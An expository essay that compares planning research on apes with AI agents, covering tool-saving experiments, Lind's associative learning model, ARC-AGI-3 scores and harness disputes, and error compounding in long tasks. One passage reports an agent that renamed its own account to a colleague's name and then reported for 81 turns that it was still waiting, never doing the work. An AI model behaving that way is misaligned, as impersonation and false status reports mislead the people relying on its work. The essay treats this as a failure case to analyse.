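
The best-known spoon test with apes is *Apes save tools for future use*, which Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call published in 2006. They first taught orangutans and bonobos to use a particular tool to get a reward from an apparatus. Then they blocked the apparatus and let the ape choose between the useful tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave for a waiting room, and the experimenters cleared away whatever it had left behind. When the ape returned, it could reach the apparatus again, but could get the reward only if it had brought back the useful tool.

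*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) reports that in one experiment of 16 trials the apes waited an hour, and in another of 12 trials they waited 14 hours, including a night. The apes chose the useful tool more often than the 25% expected by chance.

Mulcahy and Call also tried to rule out that the apes were just repeating a rewarded action. In a final experiment, other apes got the reward for bringing the tool back, without having to use it. They brought it back only 2 times out of 16. If reward alone had taught the first group to carry tools, it should arguably have taught this group too. Lind objects that the connection between tool and reward was much less clear in this version and that two of the four apes never tried to solve the problem, which makes the experiment a weak control.

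In a 2008 study by Osvath and Osvath, chimpanzees and orangutans passed up a small favourite treat to take a tool that would get them a larger reward later. This shows self-control, but the ape could already want the larger reward when it chose the tool, so it may not have been preparing for a need it didn't yet feel. Other results suggest that apes pay little attention to exactly what they will need. Musgrave and colleagues cite an experiment in which apes could prepare tools for a later task that required at least eight, but made fewer than two on average.

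### Saving something to trade

Also in 2008, Dufour and Sterck ran a version of the task with chimpanzees that had learned to hand a particular object to a person in return for food. The chimpanzees succeeded in a tool task like Mulcahy and Call's, but failed when they had to pick up the object and keep it for an hour before trading it. Suddendorf and Corballis took this as evidence that apes have surprisingly poor foresight.

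Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, repeated the task with two chimpanzees and two orangutans at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden. The object to trade was a strip of bent metal, which none of the apes had preferred beforehand. The apes needed only 5 to 14 training trials to learn to trade it. In one version of the test, the ape chose one of four objects from a tray. Fifteen minutes later, a different person asked for the strip in a different place.

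A chimpanzee called Manda chose the strip and later traded it in 9 of 13 trials, and an orangutan called Naong did so in 11 of 13. The rate expected by chance is about a quarter. The other orangutan, Dunja, chose the strip in 11 of 14 trials but never traded it, because the male always took it from her.

In the other version, the apes could take as many objects as they liked from a room with nobody in it. Manda took the strip in all 12 trials but traded it in only six. The second chimpanzee took it in seven of 12 trials and traded it every time she had it.

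Osvath and Persson accept that their apes might simply have taken an object they had often been rewarded for, then handed it over when someone asked. But they point out that Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees had also been rewarded many times for their object and still didn't save it, so reward history can't be the whole explanation. Apes may also need to learn that people are reliable trading partners, and the apes at Furuvik routinely trade objects with their keepers.

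### Termite tools and hidden stones

Wild chimpanzees prepare tools without any training by experimenters. Musgrave and colleagues studied about 25 hours of video from cameras at termite nests in the Goualougo Triangle. The chimpanzees arrived with 190 of the 239 plant stems they used to fish for termites. They brought only eight of the 42 stout sticks they used to open underground nests. These sticks last for weeks and are often still lying at the nest. They brought none of the 18 twigs they used to clear holes, since they could pick those up almost anywhere.

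The chimpanzees seem to know which tools they will find at the nest and which they must bring. However, the cameras usually filmed only the area around the nest, so a chimpanzee may have seen the nest before picking its stem. Where suitable plants grew within 20 metres of a nest, the closest were about six metres away on average. The chimpanzees may also have already wanted termites when they picked the stems. Musgrave and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as at least planning for a current need.

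Santino, a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo, comes closer to challenging the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. In 1997 he began collecting stones from the moat around his island and piling them up hours before throwing them at visitors. The next year he started breaking off pieces of concrete as well. He was calm while he gathered the stones and agitated while he threw them, so he seemed to be preparing for a mood he wasn't yet in. But nobody recorded in detail how the first piles came about, and critics have argued that this makes the behaviour hard to interpret.

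Osvath and Karvonen therefore watched Santino closely at the start of the 2010 season. On the first day, he made aggressive displays before trying to throw, and a guide moved the visitors back each time. The next day he tried twice more, with the same result. After the visitors left, he fetched a heap of hay from indoors, placed it near the visitors' area and put projectiles under it. When the group returned an hour later, he was sitting calmly beside the hay, and he threw one of the projectiles without any display. Neither the researchers nor the keepers had seen him hide projectiles before.

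Over the season, the researchers found 46 projectiles on the island, 35 of them hidden under hay or behind logs and rocks. Santino displayed before seven of eight throws or attempts with visible projectiles, but before none of the eight throws he made with projectiles from hiding places. This is good evidence that he hid projectiles on purpose. It is weaker evidence that he was planning for a need he did not yet feel, because he made hiding places only on days when visitors had already come, and he may still have been annoyed with them. The evidence also comes from only one animal, and nobody can repeat the moment when he first thought of using hay.

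### How a learner could pass without foresight

*Associative learning* means learning that a cue or action is followed by reward, without representing future events. Critics had long suspected that apes could pass spoon tests this way. Lind built a mathematical model to test whether they could.

The model keeps two kinds of memory. The first, v(S→B), is the learned value of doing behaviour B in situation S. The second, w(S), is the learned value of the situation itself. This second memory allows something neutral to become rewarding because it leads to a reward, as a click does for an animal that has often heard one just before getting food. When the animal does B in situation S and ends up in situation S′, the model updates both memories:

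Δv(S→B) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u(S′) is the inborn value of the new situation, which is high for food and zero for a plastic tube, and α is the learning rate. Each memory moves part of the way toward the value of what came next.

Suppose an ape picks up a tube, uses it on the apparatus and gets food. Lind gave the food a value of 6 and set α to 0.2. If the learned values start at zero and we ignore a small cost for each action, the first success raises the value of the apparatus to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The tube's value stays at zero because the apparatus had no value when the ape reached it. On the second success, picking up the tube leads to an apparatus worth 1.2, so the tube's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. With enough practice, value spreads back from the food through the apparatus to the tube, until the tube is worth almost as much as the food.

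The model then chooses between behaviours with probability

Pr(S→B) = exp(βv(S→B)) / Σ exp(βv(S→B′))

where the sum covers every available behaviour and β controls how strongly the model favours the most valuable ones. Lind set β to 1, which makes a behaviour about seven times as likely as one whose value is 2 points lower.

When the simulated ape chooses an object, it tends to take the tube because it has learned to value doing so. It doesn't have to imagine the apparatus. A 14-hour delay hardly matters, because the learned values are long-term memories.

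Lind ran the model on 500 simulated animals for each of two studies: Mulcahy and Call's, and a 2017 study in which ravens saved a stone for an apparatus or a bottle cap to trade with a person. The simulations matched the main results of both and reproduced the ravens' better performance. The ravens had 35 training trials with the bottle cap and had already learned that the useless objects never led to food. The simulated ravens also turned down a small treat, which looks like self-control, because the treat was worth only 2 and the learned values of the stone and the cap had grown larger than that.

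Without w, Lind's model no longer learned to take the tool and increasingly chose the treat. Experimenters who rule out only this simpler kind of learning haven't ruled out associative learning in general.

The model depends on the animals having practised with the useful object beforehand and on their still being rewarded for the right choice during the test. Lind suggests testing without rewards, so that the animals can't learn as they go. The model overestimated how often the apes in Mulcahy and Call's final experiment would bring the tool, and it underestimated how well the ravens would do with the stone.

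The simulations show that associative learning alone could produce these results, but not that the apes or ravens relied on it. Dufour and Sterck's results also fit poorly with Lind's explanation. If practice makes an object valuable in itself, their chimpanzees should have saved the object they had so often traded for food.

### Harder tests of foresight

Researchers can make a planning test harder to pass by association if they change which tool will be useful. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), a team that included people from both sides of the debate, did this in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. The crows first learned to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with its own apparatus. In the test, a crow saw one apparatus with food in it. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it chose from the three tools, a ball and a piece of apple. Ten minutes after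 that, it could go back to the apparatus.

The crows had practised this sequence only with the stick, and the tests used the stone and the hook on alternate trials. A crow that chose the object with the best reward history should have taken the stick. Three of the four crows chose the correct tool in 9, 7 and 7 of 10 trials, and the fourth did so in 3, where chance would be 2. Lind's model could not do this as it stands, because it responds only to what is in front of it. But a crow might remember which apparatus it had just seen and pick the tool that went with it, without thinking about what would happen next. Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing the apparatus while the crow watches, to see whether it then takes the apple rather than a tool.

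Young children can also fail this kind of test. Boeckle and colleagues cite a study in which children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they had come to value, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random, even though they remembered the problem. Some children who pass simpler spoon tests may therefore be relying on association too.

Critics had pointed out that apes in tool-saving studies never did anything to protect their tools and often lost them. Mulcahy (2018), in *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, reports that Riau, an orangutan at Singapore Zoo, started wedging a long, heavy stick into the fence between uses. In a follow-up experiment, he hung it up on 59 of 60 occasions when more food was coming, but on only one of 12 when Mulcahy had shown him that the food container was empty. He never hung up a light stick, which was easy to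 hold. Riau seems to have expected to use the heavy stick again, but the wait was only a minute and he presumably wanted the food throughout.

The clearest attempts to test whether animals can act for a need they do not yet feel have used birds that hide food. Experiments suggest that scrub jays and Eurasian jays can store food for a later need that differs from what they want at the time. Lind leaves these birds out of the model because hiding food and eating it involve different motivations, and because the birds probably have inherited specialisations for hiding food. Those specialisations also make it difficult to draw conclusions about apes from the bird experiments.

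### Preparing for two possible outcomes

Planning for later often means preparing for more than one outcome. Jonathan Redshaw and Suddendorf tested this with a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter drops a reward into the top, and it comes out of one of two exits at random. To be sure of catching it, a child or ape has to hold a hand under each exit.

*Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* reports that 4-year-olds cover both exits on their first try and keep doing so, while 2-year-olds rarely do at first. Elephants did about as well as the 2-year-olds. In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) report that five of 14 apes and monkeys (three chimpanzees, one orangutan and one capuchin) covered both exits without training. All five later went back to covering only one, which they should not have done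 if they had understood why using two hands was better.

Apes might fail to cover two exits because they find the action awkward. In *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes* (2018), Lambert and Osvath gave chimpanzees two separate tubes. The chimpanzees covered both on 24.4% of trials when a reward was certain to fall from each tube, but on only 3.4% when a single reward would fall from one or the other. The low rate with two certain rewards suggests that the action itself is a problem, but the much lower rate with one reward suggests that uncertainty about where it will fall matters too.

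Another team, led by Jan Engelmann, taught chimpanzees the action before testing them. In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (2023), a piece of food sat on each of two tipping platforms, and a human competitor dropped a stone down a tube to knock food off. The chimpanzees could save the food by holding the platforms steady. They held both on 72% of trials when a forked tube could send the stone to either platform, and on 49% when a single tube led to only one.

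Redshaw and Suddendorf accept that the difference could reflect an understanding of alternative outcomes, but point out that the forked tube had an exit above each piece of food, so it may just have drawn attention to both. A chimpanzee might also want to protect the left piece and the right piece without considering that only one was in danger. On the first trial, almost as many chimpanzees held both platforms under the single tube (seven of 16) as under the forked tube (eight of 16).

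In *Invited Reply*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) agree that the second exit was a possible confound. They say that one of their earlier experiments didn't have this problem and that chimpanzees in it stopped searching once they had found a reward, which suggests that the animals weren't simply trying to get both rewards. But chimpanzees failed another of the team's tests, which required them to choose between a place that certainly held food and one that only might.

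Later results are just as mixed. With a tube shaped like an upside-down U, more than half of the chimpanzees tested covered both ends without training. In *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, great apes used the contents of one cup to decide where else to look, but did worse once researchers added control trials. Some chimpanzees can probably prepare for two outcomes in the right circumstances, but human children do so far more reliably by age five.

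### What a spoon test would show about an AI system

Lind's model is related to *reinforcement learning*, in which AI agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Daw's *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* describes a leading theory of dopamine in which animals similarly learn sequences of actions by reinforcement and chaining, without search. An AI agent trained this way could pass Mulcahy and Call's test without predicting anything, so passing would be weak evidence of foresight in an AI system, as it is in an ape.

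Lind also cites AlphaZero's success at chess to show how powerful associative learning can be. But AlphaZero relies on a search program as well as learning, so its results don't show what a learner can do without looking ahead.

Some agents do learn to predict the future. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to collect apples from two patches in a simple video game. The reward for each step in a patch shrank the longer the agent stayed, so it had to decide when to leave. The best number of steps to stay, n, is the one that gives the highest average reward, including travel time:

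E(n) = [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n)] / (x + n)

where r(i) is the reward on step i, and x is the number of steps between patches. In this game, r(i) = 30e^(−0.01i). If the next patch is 20 steps away, it is best to leave after 57 steps. If it is 100 steps away, it is best to stay for 115.

One of the agents learned a world model and practised on imagined sequences of 15 steps. Fonseca and colleagues report that its decisions about when to leave came closer to this ideal than those of standard agents without a world model. They credit its ability to anticipate, though the agents also differed in other ways. The agent was anticipating that a patch would run out, not that its own needs would change, since the value of an apple did not depend on how hungry the agent was.

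Most artificial agents have one fixed objective, so they never have to set aside a current goal for a different one later. Many also learn to maximise their total reward over a whole game, so future rewards affect their choices from the start. Tests of whether a human or chimpanzee will act for a need they do not yet feel therefore have no direct equivalent for these agents.

To test an agent for foresight, researchers would have to give it a need it had never had before and enough information to predict that need. If they built an agent that needs both food and water, it might collect water before it was thirsty. But if it had often run short of water in training, it could have learned to do this in the same way that Lind's simulated apes learned to take the tube.

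A language model has no hunger or thirst to set aside when it plans for a later need. It can suggest packing a spoon for a camping trip, but that may only reflect the many packing lists in its training data. A more useful test is whether an agent keeps what it will need later in a long task, such as notes on what it has found. This test doesn't depend on whether the agent feels anything.

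## Planning when the rules and the goal must be discovered

Notes matter even more when an agent isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out. In March 2026 the leading AI models could hardly get through the first level of a simple game under these conditions. By September the best model needed fewer actions than a typical person, provided its harness let it keep its earlier reasoning.

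### What the planner has to find out

Without the rules that a PDDL problem supplies, a planner can learn what an action does only by trying it. Before it can plan, it has to build a world model from what it observes and guess what counts as winning. Failures are also harder to diagnose, because the error may be in the plan itself or in the rules or goal the planner assumed.

The main test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation, an American nonprofit, released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each game as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, and in some games can also undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels, of which the first is easy and the later ones combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers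 and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, move and collide.

In a game called cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the container's orientation determines which side gets the paint, and the player wins by recreating a small pattern shown in the top-left corner. Players have to work all of this out without being told. The rest is ordinary sequential planning, putting the turns and dips in the right order. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels, and two couldn't get past the second.

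Random trial and error makes little progress. A player who can click anywhere has 4,096 options for one move and almost 17 million possible sequences of two moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes an early competition won by an agent that learned which actions changed the screen but otherwise explored more or less at random. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions. By comparison, the first level of one public game takes fewer than five actions, and the sixth takes about 50.

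### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience of a new game a player needs. The score for a level is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, and neither does running code. Later levels carry more weight, so in a six-level game the last level makes up 29% of the score and the first only 5%. Agents get a little extra credit for beating the human median, up to a cap.

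Under this scoring, an agent that finished only the first level of every six-level game, in twice as many actions as a person, would score 1.2%. The four leading models that the foundation tested at launch scored less than that, between 0.1% and 0.5%.

For the human baseline, the foundation brought almost 500 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They received no instructions and had only one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

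The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least one person solved each game. In the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on these games, so a score of 100% is far above average. The medians for late levels include only people who were good enough to finish those levels.

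### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a single score for each model without naming the harness, but other reports identify the harness for most of the important scores. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the Standard scores of the three models after it.

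| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 70.3% | 100% |

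Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% is almost certainly a Provider Adapter score, because Faisal reports that the model's 81.2% is the highest score on the Standard harness. For the same reason, the 99.1% that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored in November is almost certainly a Provider Adapter score too.

Most smaller models are far behind. This autumn, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small 2.6%, on harnesses that ARC Prize doesn't specify. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35%. But DeepSeek's model and Inkling scored about 80% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids and must find the rule connecting them. A model can evidently be good at finding a rule in examples that someone else has chosen and still be bad at discovering rules through its own actions.

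### How the spring models failed

ARC Prize studied 160 replays of games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. AI coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written solution to the game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but not how to use it. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had observed the paint key's effect. It never combined the two into "turn the container, then dip it", and it scored zero.

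The models also mistook the games for others they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about sand or flooding an area with colour. In ls20, the player moves around a map and transforms a symbol until it matches a target, but GPT-5.5 took the game for Breakout, in which the player breaks bricks. GPT-5.5 wasted its moves testing rules from other games. A person might start with the same sort of guess, and some of these guesses would help.

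Winning one level didn't always help a model with the next. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions after wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character, a mistake that didn't matter in that level's layout. The second level required the player to push things and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them in and never recovered. Success on the first trial is one of the better signs that an ape has a plan, but Opus succeeded on the first trial with a false idea of how the game worked.

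Opus tended to commit early to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often described the right one and then failed to act on it. In ar25, where movements are mirrored, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept returning to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is a little indirect because its reasoning wasn't visible in the official test, so ARC Prize had to run it again in a special mode.

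The harness may have caused some of this indecision. When OpenAI examined the official setup in July, it found that the setup discarded all the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, leaving the model only its past moves and brief notes. If GPT-5.5 had the same problem, it would have had to interpret the game afresh each time, which would help explain why its interpretation kept changing. GPT-5 got stuck in loops on the 8-puzzle under similar conditions.

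### What GPT-6 Astra wrote down

GPT-6 Astra kept unusually compact and precise notes. In s5i5, a game about extending and rotating coloured mechanisms, it wrote out a plan before acting on it, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. Other notes recorded how the mechanisms were arranged and which cell to click for each operation. In another game, Astra noted where its character would be on a given turn, which way it would be facing and whether it would be carrying anything.

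Together, these notes record the available actions, the current state and the steps still to take, which is much of what a PDDL file would contain. Astra was turning an unfamiliar game into a problem with stated rules, a type of problem the best models could already solve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

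Replays can't show that good notes caused the high scores, because a model that understands a game will also write better notes about it. Experiments that change how a model records what it learns are more informative. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote each game's rules as a Python program, checked the program against everything it had seen, and used it to plan before acting. It scored 58% on the public games and finished 15 of the 25. The public games are easier than the private ones on which GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

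In *Schema* (2026), the same models played the same public games and scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with the basic harness, and between 86.1% and 99.2% with tools for writing a program of the rules, checking it and planning with it. The researchers then removed only the planning tool. In one level, the agent took 233 actions to finish without the tool, compared with 65 with it. It planned badly even though its world model was apparently fine, as the program correctly reproduced all 252 transitions it had been checked against.

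The newest models need less help. In *Tycho* (Lehmann, 2026), they averaged at least 98.68% on the public games in every condition tested. The GPT-6.2 models still used fewer actions when they wrote a program of the rules. Claude models didn't write one unprompted, but they used fewer actions when the harness automatically had them repair a faulty program.

Good record-keeping can also help a weaker model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent built on a heavily compressed open model that runs on a single graphics card. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short bursts of actions, then records which rules it has confirmed or ruled out in files it can consult later. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices,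 so the files account for only part of it.

### Does a better harness measure a better model?

The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning, and it also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see no more than the last 42 frames. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first level.

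According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores don't use company-specific settings because every model should face the same conditions. It also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize published both scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for using the higher one to announce an era of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

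The foundation has good reason to distrust harnesses, because they can contain their designers' knowledge of the games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. The results from *Schema* and the other program-writing agents come from the same public games, so they are weaker evidence of how those agents would perform on unfamiliar games.

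Letting a model keep its earlier reasoning is different, because it adds no information about any game. The people in the San Francisco tests remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter score is the fairer one for comparing models with people. However, retained reasoning also works as a notepad, which the participants didn't have. They also couldn't write and run programs, so agents that do have a clear advantage over them.

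Astra's results suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

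### Fewer actions, but a much larger bill

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. The foundation had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

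The comparison may make the models look better than they are, though. Testers earned $5 for finishing a game and nothing for saving moves, and pressing a key took no effort. They had little reason to plan before acting, like the adults who fetched one tool just to see what would happen. Astra wasn't told about the scoring either, but it could reason at length before each move without using any actions. The action count also leaves out what a player learned before the test.

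Astra cost far more than the human testers. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 private games, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted, plus the bonus for finishing. ARC Prize also estimates that a brain running at 20 watts uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session, which would be less than a cent of electricity. That isn't comparable with Astra's bill, which also covers hardware and staff, and ARC Prize doesn't report how much electricity Astra used. Still, the difference is so large that people very likely need much less energy.

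With the Provider Adapter, Astra cost less to run on the games at maximum reasoning effort ($17,332) than with none ($23,457), perhaps because it planned better and made fewer moves.

### Closed games and untrained apes

ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and each game has fixed rules and a fixed goal. A planner in the real world may face other people's decisions, unreliable equipment, and goals that change halfway through.

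It's also hard to know how unfamiliar the games still are to the models. The foundation believes that developers' models were trained on many puzzles similar to those in its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended this. It deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, but developers have been able to create practice games in the same format since March. Outsiders can't tell how much any such practice contributed to the rise in scores.

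There don't seem to be any ARC-AGI-3 results for chimpanzees, and existing computer experiments with apes are poor substitutes because the animals learn the goal through repeated rewards. In the numeral and colour-order tests, apes trained on a single rule, sometimes for more than 2,000 trials, and in the cursor mazes the goal never changed. By contrast, a person playing ARC-AGI-3 gets one attempt lasting a few minutes.

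A chimpanzee might fail at cd82 only because it never realised that the coloured cells stood for objects. The apes at Leipzig Zoo could see and touch their maze, but they didn't have to discover the goal or the rules, because the goal was obvious from the start and the pellet fell as any object would.

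## Plans that take hours, days or longer

A person can play an ARC-AGI-3 game in minutes, and nothing in it changes until they act. Writing a large program or running a shop takes days or months, and in that time deliveries arrive late and early mistakes go unnoticed. AI agents have improved quickly at long tasks. By November 2026, the best public models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. But an agent can complete a long task by deciding each step as it goes, so the figure doesn't measure how far ahead it plans.

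### What a long plan needs besides lookahead

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent at work in a simulated software company. It had to use the company chat to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the staff directory for Alex, then sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and it never copied the code.

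The plan "ask, copy, start" was good, so looking further ahead wouldn't have helped. A long plan also requires the planner to remember the goal, split up the work, notice when a step has failed, and replan. This agent never checked whether its message had reached Alex, so it had no reason to try anything else.

Remembering the goal is hard because a harness often has to summarise a long history to save space. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, points out that a summary can leave out safety instructions, since these may not come up again until the agent breaks them. Splitting the work helps with search, and it also lets the agent check each finished part before it builds on a mistake.

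Agents often fail to make these checks. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by six systems in which several agents worked together. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents catch their mistakes and succeed. The labels came from an AI model, which placed the origin of the error earlier than human labellers did in 37 of the 88 runs where the two were compared.

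Replanning often takes more than going back to an earlier point. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. Some actions also can't be undone. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which an earlier request was still going through, or arrived twice. Leading models made the same change a second time in 56% to 74% of cases, which could mean paying twice if the request were a payment.

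### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has N steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole task. If errors are independent, the chance of success is

P = pᴺ

At 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing every step falls just below 50% after 69 steps and below 1% after 500.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to give the number of steps H that an agent can complete with a chosen success rate s:

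H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the agent repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired error. Putting p = 0.999 into the formula gives about 693 steps, ten times as many as before. An agent that got 99.9% of steps right and repaired nothing would do equally well. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a seemingly tiny improvement on a short test can make a very large difference on a long task.

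This assumes that the agent repairs an error immediately and without loss. Wang and colleagues give a more realistic example, with made-up numbers, in which errors can persist. At each step, the agent has a 3% chance of making an error. After an error, each further step has a 5% chance of ruining the task. If the agent never notices its errors, there is about a 10% chance that the task has not been ruined after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of noticing and fixing an error at each step, this rises to about 60%.

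### Errors are not independent

Research since 2025 has found that one error can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

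The researchers then wrote their own history to replace the models' earlier answers. Even when every answer in this history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history seems to reduce accuracy somewhat by itself. Adding wrong answers reduced accuracy further, including in larger models.

Written reasoning largely solved this problem. Earlier mistakes didn't affect the reasoning models, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't carry out four steps, while the related reasoning model R1 managed more than 100. All the models had been given the plan, so they differed in how well they carried it out. Difficulty carrying out a plan probably also explains many of the Tower of Hanoi failures.

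Asking for more steps can also make the early ones harder. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested two open reasoning models on a short and a long version of the same problem. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the steps both versions shared when they had to complete twice as many steps in total. The longer lists in the prompt seem to have been the largest cause.

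Other evidence seemed to suggest the opposite. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so 50% would become 25%. Ord changed his mind in 2026 because success rates fall more slowly than that as tasks get longer. By one estimate that Zhao cites, a model that completes half the tasks of a given length would complete about 27% to 35% of tasks twice as long. For people, the figure would be about 41%.

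Zhao shows that differences between tasks could make the failure rate fall over time, even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. For example, an agent might never fail on half of its tasks and have a 50% chance of failing in each hour of the others. It would complete 75% of one-hour tasks and 62.5% of two-hour tasks. The average failure rate would drop from 25% in the first hour to about 17% of the remaining tasks in the second, because the agent would already have failed many of the hard tasks. The risk in each task wouldn't have changed. To find out what happens within a task, researchers have to check the steps along the way.

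### Measuring tasks in human hours

The best-known measure of how well AI systems handle longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a system's *time horizon* as the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, or uses an estimate if it has no reliable times. The AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

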